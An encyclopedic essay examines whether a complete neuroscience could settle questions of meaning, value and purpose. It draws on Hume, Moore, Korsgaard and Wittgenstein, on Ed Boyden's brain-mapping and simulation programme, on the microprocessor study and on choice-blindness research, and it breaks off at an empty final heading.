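# Whether a complete science of the brain would settle questions of meaning, values and purpose

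## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Neuroscience studies how brains and nervous systems work, and complete neuroscience is an imagined end state in which people know every fact about the brain's structure and workings and can use those facts to predict and explain. Some neuroscientists and philosophers expect that people could learn from it what they value, what they should value and what gives a life its meaning, and learn this better than by looking inward. Their opponents hold that such questions call for reasons and interpretation, which no account of how the brain works supplies. The dispute rests on an older one over naturalism about value, the view that facts about value are facts of the kind the sciences study.

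Suppose a forty-year-old engineer, well paid and good at her job, has spent a year considering whether to leave it for a charity that fights malaria. Neuroscience is now complete, and she is given a perfect brain scan. The scan could show how strongly she wants to go, whether the wish will last, how much of it comes from boredom with her present employer, and how she would probably feel about either choice in ten years. She would be foolish to ignore all this. Whether she could learn from it what to do is harder to say, and depends partly on what purpose her own reflection was serving.

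### Introspection and deliberation

Some of that reflection is introspection, which means finding out about one's own mental states by attending to them directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives minimum conditions for it. The process must aim at judgements about one's own mind only, and about what is going on there now or was a moment ago. Studying a readout of one's own brain activity does not qualify, because other people could learn the same thing in the same way. Because of the time limit, the engineer can introspect her present excitement about the charity, but not whether she will be lonely there next winter. According to the same entry, no major contemporary philosopher thinks that introspection reaches the whole mind. It cannot reach early visual processing, and most philosophers of mind would say the same of character traits. Experiments on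 "choice blindness" have also raised doubts about people's accounts of their own choices. For several things the engineer needs to know, then, introspection is not an alternative to the scan.

Much of what people call reflection, however, is thinking about the matter in question rather than inspecting one's own mind. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that a person asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" answers by thinking about world affairs, not by inspecting a belief. Richard Moran made a similar point about desires and intentions. When asked what we want, we normally consider the thing itself and make up our minds. So the engineer, asked whether she really wants to leave, will think about malaria, the charity's record and her daughter's school fees. A scan taken halfway through would correctly show that she has not decided.

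This kind of thinking is central to Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 Tanner Lectures on Human Values. People can step back from any desire they notice and ask, "Is this desire really a reason to act?" That question is normative, meaning that it concerns what ought to be done, believed or valued, as opposed to what is the case. Korsgaard says that our knowledge of our own mental states is no more certain than our knowledge of anything else, so evidence that introspection is unreliable does not damage her argument. Even if brain scans were better than introspection in every respect, someone would still have to show that they could replace deliberation.

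### Meaning, value and purpose

People use the word "meaning" for three different questions. The first is what the engineer values, which is a fact about her wants, commitments and priorities, whether or not they are good ones. The second is what is worth valuing, or what there is good reason to want or care about, and she may be mistaken about this. The third is whether life has a purpose. She could be quite sure that she values relieving suffering, unsure whether it is worth giving up her career for, and convinced that the universe has no purpose.

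Questions about purpose can be ambiguous in scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) distinguishes meaning *in* life, which a person's life can have more or less of, from the meaning *of* life, which concerns the human species as a whole. Most analytic philosophers now write about meaning in life. A believer may connect the two by holding that God has a plan for the universe and that a person's life has meaning to the degree that it advances that plan.

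Felt meaning is the experience that one's life or an event matters. People can report it, and researchers can measure it. Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that supplies whatever experiences its user would like, shows why many philosophers distinguish feeling that a life is meaningful from its being meaningful. A life spent in the machine could be happy, and the machine could presumably supply a feeling of significance too, yet very few philosophers regard such a life as a plausible example of a meaningful one.

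How much a scan could establish depends on which theory of meaning in life is true. Subjectivists hold that a life is meaningful because of the person's own attitudes, such as what the person cares about most. If subjectivists are right, a complete account of the engineer's attitudes would largely settle whether the engineer's life is meaningful. Objectivists reply with cases like the man who devotes himself to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. He may care intensely about this, but they see no meaning in it. Susan Wolf combines the two positions: "Meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness." On her view, a scan could detect the attraction but not whether the project deserved it. Van Gogh's life seems to many people to have gained meaning from the reception of his paintings after his death, which no scan of his brain could have recorded. Whether subjectivism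 or objectivism is right is itself a philosophical question, so a neuroscientist who infers meaning from a person's attitudes has already sided with subjectivism.

### Grades of completeness

"Complete" can also mean several things. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of emulating a brain into studying its activity, reconstructing its structure and simulating it. For questions of value, it is more useful to distinguish a full map, a predictive simulation and an explanation that a person can follow.

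A full map would include a connectome, which records all the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. The engineer would learn very little from the connectome alone, since someone would still have to work out what the circuits do. A predictive simulation would be far more useful to her. If it were run forward under each choice, it might show her at fifty saying that she regrets having left. But nobody might know why it showed this, because a simulation with as many working parts as a brain may be about as hard to understand as a brain.

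An explanation she could follow might be that she would regret leaving because she depends, more than she realises, on colleagues who share her skills. With only the forecast, she can heed it or defy it, but the explanation also lets her look for a post at the charity with such colleagues. Neuroscientists mostly seek mechanistic explanations, which account for something by its parts, their activities and their organisation. A correct explanation of this sort may not be short or simple enough for the person it describes to follow.

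### How a finding can bear on a value question

A finding about the brain may answer a value question outright, correct a factual belief on which someone's answer rests, or discredit the source of a judgement. These results are very different, and people can easily claim one when they have only shown another.

A good enough brain scan might show what the engineer values. But a finding could settle what is *worth* valuing only if it didn't rely on a value judgement from somewhere else. The main dispute is whether any finding could do that.

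Correction is more modest and much less controversial. In *Of Virtue and Vice in general*, the opening part of Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume allowed reason only two ways to influence conduct. We can use it to learn that something exists which suits one of our passions, or to find the means of getting what we want. He imagines seeing a fruit from a distance, wrongly supposing it to be delicious, and then choosing the wrong way to reach it. Both are errors of fact, and correcting them changes his behaviour but not his taste in fruit. Similarly, the engineer may believe that she would be happier at the charity, and the scan may show that she would not. This removes her reason for going if that reason was happiness, but hardly affects it if she was going because children die of malaria.

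A debunking argument is an argument that a judgement deserves less trust because of the process that produced it. Korsgaard gives the example of a lawyer whose rich client has died, apparently leaving his money to medical research. Among his papers she finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could suppress it. The thought disgusts her, but she has read Hume and believes her disgust is a response to the general tendency of unjust acts to bring down the system of justice. This act, done in secret, would do no harm and would pay for research. Her disapproval now seems poorly grounded to her, and she is inclined to set it aside.

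Korsgaard then asks why the lawyer should stop there. Her new inclination to do the useful thing is also just an inclination, and she can ask whether it is really a reason. Knowing the cause of the disapproval has weakened one consideration but given her nothing to put in its place. Nor does it show that suppressing the will would be right, since a judgement from an unreliable source can still be true. The lawyer also relied on the standard that a feeling shaped by an act's usual effects has no authority when those effects are missing. Anyone who debunks a judgement by pointing to its causes in the brain will need some standard of this kind.

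### Hume's gap and Moore's open question

The best-known obstacle to answering questions of worth from facts is a remark that Hume added at the end of his section on moral distinctions. In every system of morality he had met, he wrote, the author reasons for a while about God or human affairs in sentences joined by "is" and "is not", and then suddenly every sentence has an "ought" or an "ought not" in it. Hume wanted a reason for this change, since it seemed to him inconceivable that the new relation could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". Later philosophers took from the passage the principle known as the is-ought gap, that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only say what is. The engineer's case gives an example:

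> Working for the charity would satisfy her more over her lifetime than her present job would.
> Therefore she ought to work for the charity.

The conclusion does not follow as it stands. It follows if one adds that she ought to do whatever would satisfy her most over her lifetime, but this missing premise contains an "ought" already. Better scans would make the first line more precise and more certain. On Hume's argument they would not supply the premise. (Sam Harris, among other naturalists, denies that the gap stands in the way of a science of values.)

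If "good" simply meant "what satisfies a person most", the step from satisfaction to goodness would need no further support. G. E. Moore (1903) argued in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that no such definition can succeed. One definition he examined was that to be good is to be something "which we desire to desire". Suppose the scan shows that the engineer desires to desire a life of service. She can still intelligibly ask whether it is good to desire to desire such a life, and she is not asking whether she has a further desire. Moore concluded that she has two different notions in mind. He allowed that whatever we desire to desire might be good, but this would be a substantive discovery about good things and would not give the meaning of "good".

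This is the open question argument, and Moore thought it worked against any proposed definition, whether in terms of pleasure, approval or anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) finds no consensus on the argument's merits after more than a century of discussion. One influential reply is that two concepts may pick out a single property, as "water" and "H2O" do.

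### The two views

Those who expect complete neuroscience to settle these questions can start from the fact that people value things with their brains. Everything the engineer cares about, including what she has never noticed she cares about, makes some difference to how her brain works, and introspection shows her only part of this at best. Hume partly supports this side. He located vice and virtue in the feelings that actions arouse in those who contemplate them, and held that in giving a reason for the feeling "we sufficiently explain the vice or virtue". Brains also step back from desires, weigh them and endorse them, so a complete science could predict what the engineer would endorse if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. If what is worth valuing for her is simply what she would endorse under those conditions, the science could tell her what it is, and could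 do so more reliably than she could by thinking it over when tired. Anyone who says that something is still missing then has to explain what it is and how creatures with brains come to know about it.

Wittgenstein (1965) states the opposing view most boldly in *Lecture on Ethics*. He imagines an omniscient person who writes a book recording every movement of every body and every state of mind of every human being who ever lived. The book would include everything a complete neuroscience could discover and much more, but Wittgenstein claims that it would "contain nothing that we would call an ethical judgment". It could describe a murder in full physical and psychological detail, along with the rage of those who heard of it, but the murder would be on the same level as the fall of a stone. The book could include the fact of which road is right for a given destination, but not the judgment that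 someone who behaves badly, and has no wish to behave better, ought to wish it. Defenders of this view can add that predicting a choice does not supply a reason for it. If a simulation forecasts that the engineer will choose the charity after full reflection, it does so by tracing how she will respond to the deaths from malaria and the cost to her family. She has to weigh those considerations, and the forecast is not an additional one. Other people also make sense of her choice through her reasons, aims and situation, which is the kind of interpretive understanding that Paul Ricoeur defended against the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux. People on this side disagree about where the answers do come from. Moore believed that we recognise truths about goodness without inferring them from anything else, while Korsgaard thinks that a desire becomes a reason when it survives reflection. Wittgenstein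 thought that ethics "can be no science" and adds nothing to our knowledge, though he said that he would not for his life ridicule the urge behind it.

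## Ed Boyden's plan to reach the meaning of life by mapping and simulating brains

Ed Boyden, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), invents tools for observing and controlling brains. In Lamb's *Ed Boyden, the neurotechnologist who hopes ‘to cure all disease’* (2019), an interview for the engineering magazine *E&T*, he said his biggest hope for them was that "we'll be more enlightened beings and know what the meaning of life is". He also hoped we would learn "what we should all do to be happy", and saw curing all disease as a by-product.

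In Conversations with Tyler's *Ed Boyden on Minding your Brain* (2019), Boyden told the economist Tyler Cowen that he became obsessed at eight or nine with whether science could address the meaning of life. When he won a 2016 Breakthrough Prize, he said that successful brain research would let people start to answer questions such as "What should I do?" and "Why am I here?" In Core Memory's podcast interview *The Grand Quest To Simulate Life* (2026), he suggested that if scientists understood what the brain does when someone makes an ethical or empathetic judgement, they might be able to recreate it in a machine. He was talking about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), and did not connect the remark with life's purpose.

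The biologist E. O. Wilson made a similar forecast in 1975, in the last chapter of *Sociobiology*. He thought that emotion and ethical judgement would become clear only once scientists could take the brain's machinery apart on paper, cell by cell, and put it back together. Simulations could then be used to estimate the full range of human behaviour. Wilson was less cheerful than Boyden about the result. He warned that people might find a mechanistic explanation of themselves hard to accept, and quoted Albert Camus on how a person feels like a stranger in a universe without illusions. He added that we still had another hundred years before this happened.

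### Recording, controlling, mapping and simulating

Boyden's programme rests on an analogy with physics. Physicists have a short list of particles and forces, which engineers used to design lasers and microchips. Boyden calls such a list of parts and interactions the "ground truth" of a field, and he wants one for brains, though it would be much longer. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) mention hundreds of brain regions, thousands of cell types and perhaps millions of types of molecule. They argue that with so many candidates, almost any hypothesis about which part does what will be wrong, so neuroscientists should measure the parts first.

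The first step is to record a brain's activity. Boyden's group is developing molecules that make neurons blink when they are active, so a microscope can follow each one. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in living people, is too coarse for this. Each block of an fMRI scan contains tens to hundreds of thousands of neurons (Boyden, 2016, *How the Brain Is Computing the Mind*), and neighbouring neurons may be doing completely different things. Trafton (2026) reported in August, in *High-speed microscopy reveals electrical activity across the brain*, that MIT engineers had built a microscope that can image electrical activity in neurons across the brain of an entire organism.

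Recordings may show that one neuron tends to fire before another, but not that it causes the other to fire. To test that, researchers have to change the neurons' activity. Optogenetics, which Boyden invented with Karl Deisseroth, lets them do this with light. They take the gene for a light-sensitive protein from an alga or another microbe and insert it into chosen neurons. The protein turns light into electric current, so a flash of light switches the neuron on, while other proteins can be used to switch it off. Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues used optogenetics on a small cluster of cells deep in the brains of mice. When they turned on the light, the mice attacked whatever was next to them, even a rubber glove. Boyden finds this fascinating because violence is so ethically charged. He notes that the result doesn't show whether the cells produce an emotion that leads to the attack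 or just trigger the movement.

The third step, expansion microscopy, requires dead tissue. Ordinary microscopes cannot distinguish things much less than about 200 nanometres apart, and biomolecules are only a few nanometres across, so Boyden's group enlarges the specimen. They soak preserved brain tissue in the building blocks of a polymer much like the absorbent in nappies, which link up into a fine mesh. They anchor the molecules of interest to the mesh, break up the rest with enzymes and add water. The mesh swells evenly, and the tissue grows to a hundred or even ten thousand times its original volume with the molecules still in the same arrangement. An inexpensive microscope can then show both the wiring and the molecules along it. Researchers need to see the molecules because a wiring diagram does not show how fast or strong each connection is.

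Finally, the researchers would combine all these data in a computer simulation. Boyden and Körding propose to begin with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm whose 302 neurons are enough to let it feed, mate, flee and make decisions. Biologists have had its wiring diagram for decades and have more recently recorded its neural activity and the gene expression of its cells. According to Boyden and Körding, these data sets are too small for a model of the whole worm, and they are hard to combine because they come from different animals.

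Boyden and Körding propose running every kind of experiment on the same worm, then repeating this with many worms. Researchers would stimulate single neurons and groups of neurons while recording the others, to learn how each neuron affects the rest. They would then preserve the worm, expand it and map its molecules and connections. The resulting model would have to pass tests. For instance, researchers could delete an ion channel (a pore that lets charged particles through a neuron's membrane) in the model, delete the same channel in a living worm by gene editing, and compare the two. The work would then move on to the larval zebrafish, the mouse and perhaps someday the human brain. Boyden and Körding mention ethics only when they describe the human brain's capacity for "complex decisions, creative thinking and ethical outcomes".

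### Where the work stands

The distance from worm to human is very large, as these approximate counts show:

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 6,000 | whole nervous system |
| Adult fruit fly | 139,000 | 50 million | whole brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | hundreds of billions | a cubic millimetre of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 100 trillion or more | small samples |

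Researchers have built models from both complete maps. In *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, Mengdi Zhao and colleagues (2024) simulated 136 of the worm's neurons together with a soft body in a virtual fluid. Their worm zigzags towards food, much as a real one does. However, nobody had measured the strengths of the connections between neurons, so the team adjusted them until the simulated activity resembled recordings.

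In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole fly brain from its wiring and from predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to the taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. But the model does not include hunger or learning, and its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them. A real fly's interest in sugar depends a good deal on when it last ate, so the model captures a response to sugar but hardly what the fly wants.

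Experts disagree about whether anyone has simulated a brain yet. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, says computers can now simulate entire small nervous systems and simplified brains on the scale of a mammal's. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, says there is no validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. Both could be right, since a simulation may run before anyone has shown that it behaves like the animal.

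Mapping is getting faster. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes protein "barcodes" that make neurons easier to tell apart by lighting up each one in its own colour. It also describes a Google program called PATHFINDER that checks about 67,200 cubic microns of traced tissue an hour. At that rate a cubic millimetre would take about twenty months, though many copies of the program can run at once. Boyden told Core Memory that a model of a worm's brain in three to five years would be an ambitious target, and that good models of mammalian and perhaps human brains might exist in ten to fifteen. He warned that he was making these numbers up, but did not think them entirely unreasonable. He and Konrad Kording now direct the Mindspan Institute, a new non-profit that will study the molecules and wiring of the human brain.

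Even a perfect simulation of a brain might not be enough to predict how a person's life would go. Boyden said on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that simulating the brain alone might work for a short period, but that long-term moods, memory and personality might depend on the rest of the body. He also wondered whether scientists would have to map people's interactions with one another. To predict how the engineer would feel after ten years at a malaria charity, a simulation might therefore have to include her body and her future colleagues.

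### A test on a microprocessor

Suppose, though, that a simulation behaves exactly like the brain it copies. Kording had studied what scientists could learn in that situation well before he wrote the worm plan with Boyden. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check their results against how it actually works.

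Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. They had used this connectome to build a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as an animal's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each. They could record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which gave them better data than any neuroscientist has ever had.

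In one experiment they disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each "on", and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, stopped two games in 200, and stopped only one in 186. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors in the last group don't specialise in a particular game. They belong to circuits that do simple jobs such as adding, which one game happened to need when the others did not. Someone who found the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that some neurons specialise in Donkey Kong, one of the three games.

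The other methods did little better. When Jonas and Kording grouped transistors by their connections, they found several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. The activity of five transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, but none had a direct role in setting it. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms that looked rather like brain waves but were by-products of the computation. An analysis of all the transistors together did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but they do not explain how it works. None of the analyses recovered what a student of computer engineering learns, which is that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next.

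Jonas and Kording describe the understanding they wanted in terms of three levels of analysis, which the neuroscientist David Marr set out with Tomaso Poggio. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level concerns how physical parts carry out the procedure. When a chip adds two numbers, the problem is addition, the procedure is to add digit by digit and carry, and the parts are transistors wired into logic gates. Jonas and Kording had every fact about the implementation of the chip they studied, and a simulation that reproduced its behaviour. With the methods they tried, they could not work out the other two levels from these.

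The researchers admit that we should be wary of generalising from chips to brains. They also studied only the start-up of three games and deliberately applied the methods naively. But most of the differences between chips and brains ought to have made the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also has no randomness, and the researchers could manipulate it however they liked.

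### Whether better methods could find the explanation

Jonas and Kording blamed the methods and thought neuroscience could still come to understand the chip. Disabling its transistors would have been much more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition. Theory would have helped too, because a researcher who already suspects that processors contain adders can look for one. They also wanted methods that search for hierarchy or compare several processors. The worm plan follows part of this advice, since researchers would measure how each neuron affects the others as well as what goes wrong without it.

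AI might also do the extracting. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue that AI will transform the study of brain wiring, in part by helping to create a new, "functionally grounded" definition of understanding. The molecular biologist Yuri Lazebnik had already proposed that biologists understand a system when they can repair it. An AI might meet that standard for a human brain by predicting the effect of every drug and injury, yet produce no explanation that a person could follow. That would be enough for a patient with epilepsy, but not for the engineer, who wants considerations she can weigh for herself.

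An AI could presumably find the simpler explanation as well, if there is one. Boyden wrote in 2016 that the brain might turn out to be an "enormous bag of tricks", which scientists could simulate by brute force without finding a simpler way to represent it. He thought this unlikely, because people can predict one another's behaviour and share many experiences, which suggests that brains are not endlessly complicated. That is a fair reason for optimism, but people mostly predict each other's behaviour from beliefs, wishes and reasons, and there may be no equally simple description in terms of circuits.

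### From a working simulation to a purpose

If scientists had both the simulation and the explanation, they would still need a further step to answer questions about purpose. Recording, perturbing and mapping produce facts about what neurons do, and the simulation combines those facts. An explanation at Marr's computational level, which concerns what a system is for, might establish that a circuit in the worm is for finding food or that a chip is running Donkey Kong, but not that Donkey Kong is worth playing. Even working out what an agent values takes more than watching it, because Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour does not determine values.

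Boyden comes closest to supplying the step in a remark to Core Memory, where he explained understanding what ethics is as understanding what the brain does when we make an ethical judgement. But a person can understand how a judgement is made without knowing whether it is right. In 1994 users of Intel's Pentium processor discovered that it gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. A perfect simulation of the Pentium would give the same wrong answers, and an engineer could use it to trace them to the fault, but would need arithmetic to know that they were wrong. Similarly, simulating the brain of a slave-owner who sincerely judged slavery acceptable would show how he made that judgement, but not that it was wrong. In 2019 Boyden raised the idea of using simulated brain computations to build "an AI with ethical values". Anyone who tried this would have to rely on ethical views they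 already had to decide whose brain to copy, or which of its judgements to keep.

A naturalist may answer that ethics, unlike arithmetic, has no independent standard, and argue instead that what is worth valuing is whatever people would endorse if they were fully informed and reasoned without mistakes. This would be a serious way to complete Boyden's programme, but he has not defended it in any of these interviews, and none of the planned experiments would test it.

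His hope of learning what we should all do to be happy suits his methods better. Researchers could find out which circumstances make people happy and correct common mistakes about happiness. In a 2015 profile from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Boyden suggested that understanding the brain might explain "the nature of irrationality and strife", which would help anyone who already wants less of both. He often seems to mean this sort of explanation when he talks about meaning. According to MIT News, he told *New Scientist* that he wants to understand "the meaning of our thoughts and feelings". None of this would show that happiness is what makes a life meaningful, and Nozick's experience machine is a reason to doubt that it is.

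HuffPost's interviewer pressed Boyden on how brain research would help to answer the question "Why am I here?" He replied that people understand gravity and quantum mechanics separately but have not unified them. If scientists knew where human intelligence falls short, they might build what he calls a "brain coprocessor", a computer that works with the brain and extends what it can understand. Perhaps we would then learn how the universe came to be and what forces drive it, though he offered no guarantee. On this account, neuroscience would produce better thinkers, who would have to look for the answer outside the brain. Even if they learned everything about how the universe began, they might still wonder whether it has a purpose. Neither Boyden nor the interviewer raised the question "What should I do?"

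Boyden is also impressed by experiments that predict people's decisions from their brain activity up to ten seconds before they feel they are deciding. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg uses this kind of evidence to argue that there are no purposes to be found, while Boyden takes it as a reason to look for the unconscious processes that introspection misses. But his programme would still need introspection to test a theory of subjective experience. He hopes that a simulation will reveal patterns of activity with no link to behaviour, and that studying them might lead to such a theory. To test it, scientists would stimulate volunteers' brains and find out whether their experience changed, which they could hardly do without asking them. Researchers also could not identify the activity behind felt meaning unless people could say when they felt it. Boyden told Conversations with Tyler that he had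 meditated daily for about ten years, using a method he finds transformative, in which he treats the parts of his mind as members of a family and tries to understand what each is doing for him.

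## Choice blindness and the reliability of introspection

Boyden's programme would need people to report on their own minds, so the accuracy of such reports matters. In a well-known test described in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs each. Both photographs in a pair were of women's faces, and participants pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked the person to pick it up and explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden the other face behind each photograph and used sleight of hand to give the person the face they had just rejected.

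Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps on the spot, or 13%. Including suspicions they mentioned only afterwards, the figure was at most 26%. Participants who could look at each pair for as long as they liked caught slightly more swaps than those given two or five seconds. Swaps between faces that looked quite different were no easier to catch than swaps between similar ones.

Most people who missed a swap went on to explain their choice. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face now in their hand, so those reasons cannot have led to the choice. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original face, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Many answers, such as liking the nose, were too general to classify because they could have applied to either face.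 Raters scored all the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which followed a swap, and found no difference between the two groups.

Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. Psychologists call a sincere but made-up explanation confabulation. Because the made-up explanations sounded just like the others, the researchers raised the possibility that confabulation is the norm. The psychologist Nick Chater, in *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, goes further and claims that we have no stable beliefs or desires to report. These results don't justify that conclusion. Explanations that sound alike need not all be made up, just as true and false memories of a holiday can sound equally confident. The results also concern very slight preferences, formed in a few seconds between two strangers' faces, whereas the engineer has thought about malaria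 for a year.

### Reversed opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on opinions people might be expected to care about. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news. Some statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back and came off, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail traffic now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

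Participants then read three of their answers aloud and explained them, although two of the three had been reversed. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original view so plainly that three independent raters all agreed they had done so. Those who noticed a reversal usually thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. People were more likely to notice when their original rating was stronger, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of their most extreme answers. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at noticing, so they were also poor judges of how firmly they held their views.

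*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment during the 2010 Swedish election campaign, in which the researchers altered 113 voters' answers to a survey of policies that divided the left and right coalitions. The voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposing camp. The researchers concluded that 48% were willing to consider changing coalition, a figure that includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. Ten percent switched from one side to the other. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar experiment in Argentina that found no change in voting intentions.

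Beliefs closer to the meaning of life can be reversed too. In three studies reported in *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) altered people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death. A substantial share of participants defended the altered answers, and their religious attitudes then shifted substantially in the same direction. Religious people noticed the changes about as often as atheists did.

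### Whether people miss the swaps or keep quiet

In most of these experiments, researchers count a swap as missed if the participant never mentions it, but a person might notice and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, checked this with 64 people and a computer version of the task that swapped eight choices out of thirty. They measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and afterwards asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. With colour photographs, participants had mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time but later identified 84%. Some had thought they had pressed the wrong key. Most of those who never spoke up had assumed that the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight of these ten said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen, which is cooperation rather than confabulation if done knowingly.

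Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants had noticed about 65% of the swaps they failed to mention. The estimate depends heavily on the pictures. People later identified 83% of the unmentioned swaps of colour photographs, but only 29% when the pictures were black-and-white faces like those often used in earlier experiments. Their pupils widened in both cases, so they may have noticed the swapped faces and then forgotten, since people remember strangers' faces badly, or their brains may have registered a mismatch without their being aware of it. The researchers accept that their results may not fully apply to card tricks.

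Reluctance to speak up cannot fully explain why people miss swaps. In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) warned some online participants that there would be swaps and asked them to catch each one. They still missed 24%, compared with 58% for people who weren't warned. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a study from March 2026, 50 online participants chose between pairs of AI-written replies and caught only 9% of 200 swaps, though some who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

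Trust in the experimenter also matters. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues interrupted the task with a fake Windows error, which an actor posing as a researcher fixed either confidently or ineptly. Of the people who watched the inept researcher, 44% reported the next swap, compared with 11% of those who watched the competent one. Marchant and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, in which detection rose from 33% to 80% when an interviewer helped people recall in detail how they had chosen. So people often know more about their choices than the original 13% suggests, but they may need help recalling what they know or a reason to doubt what they are shown.

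### Stockings and split brains

The Lund researchers wanted to revive an older line of work. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that everyone cited the classic article but nobody was continuing its research. In that article, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. Their best-known example concerned shoppers who compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices with common-sense theories of cause and effect, which an onlooker could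 apply just as well.

This is evidence about causes, and a shopper who said that the last pair felt softer may have accurately reported how it felt to her, even if its position made it feel that way. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stocking study, likewise argues that sceptical readings of the study mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know their own sensations, and know their emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do.

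Split-brain patients show the gap between a feeling and its explanation more clearly. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. In most people the left half controls speech, and in these patients it no longer received what the right half saw. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a snow scene to the right half of a patient's brain and a chicken claw to the left half, then asked him to choose related pictures. His left hand, which the right half controls, chose a shovel, and his right hand chose a chicken. The left half had not seen the snow, so he could not mention it when asked to explain his choices. He said that the claw went with the chicken and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

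Gazzaniga later showed the right half of another patient's brain a film in which one person throws another into a fire. She said she had seen perhaps a white flash, but that she felt scared, and that maybe she didn't like the room or Gazzaniga was making her nervous. She was apparently right that she was scared but wrong about why. The engineer could make the same mistake if she felt excited about leaving and attributed the excitement to the charity when it came from boredom with her employer.

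Gazzaniga attributed such explanations to an "interpreter" in the left half of the brain. Vogel tested this idea by scanning 57 people with intact brains while they silently explained their choices of faces. When they missed a swap and explained a choice they had not made, areas involved in understanding other people were more active than when they explained a real choice. But the extra activity was all in the right half of the brain. The involvement of these areas fits the view that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, though it hardly proves that they do so when nobody has tricked them.

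Experiments with swapped photographs show just as little about present feelings. A participant who is handed the face she didn't choose and says the woman looks kind may well find her kind. In Vogel's online study, people who had missed a swap were more likely to choose the face they had first passed over when they saw the pair again. They may have really liked that face by the time they described it, even though their account of the earlier choice was false.

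### Doubts about present experience

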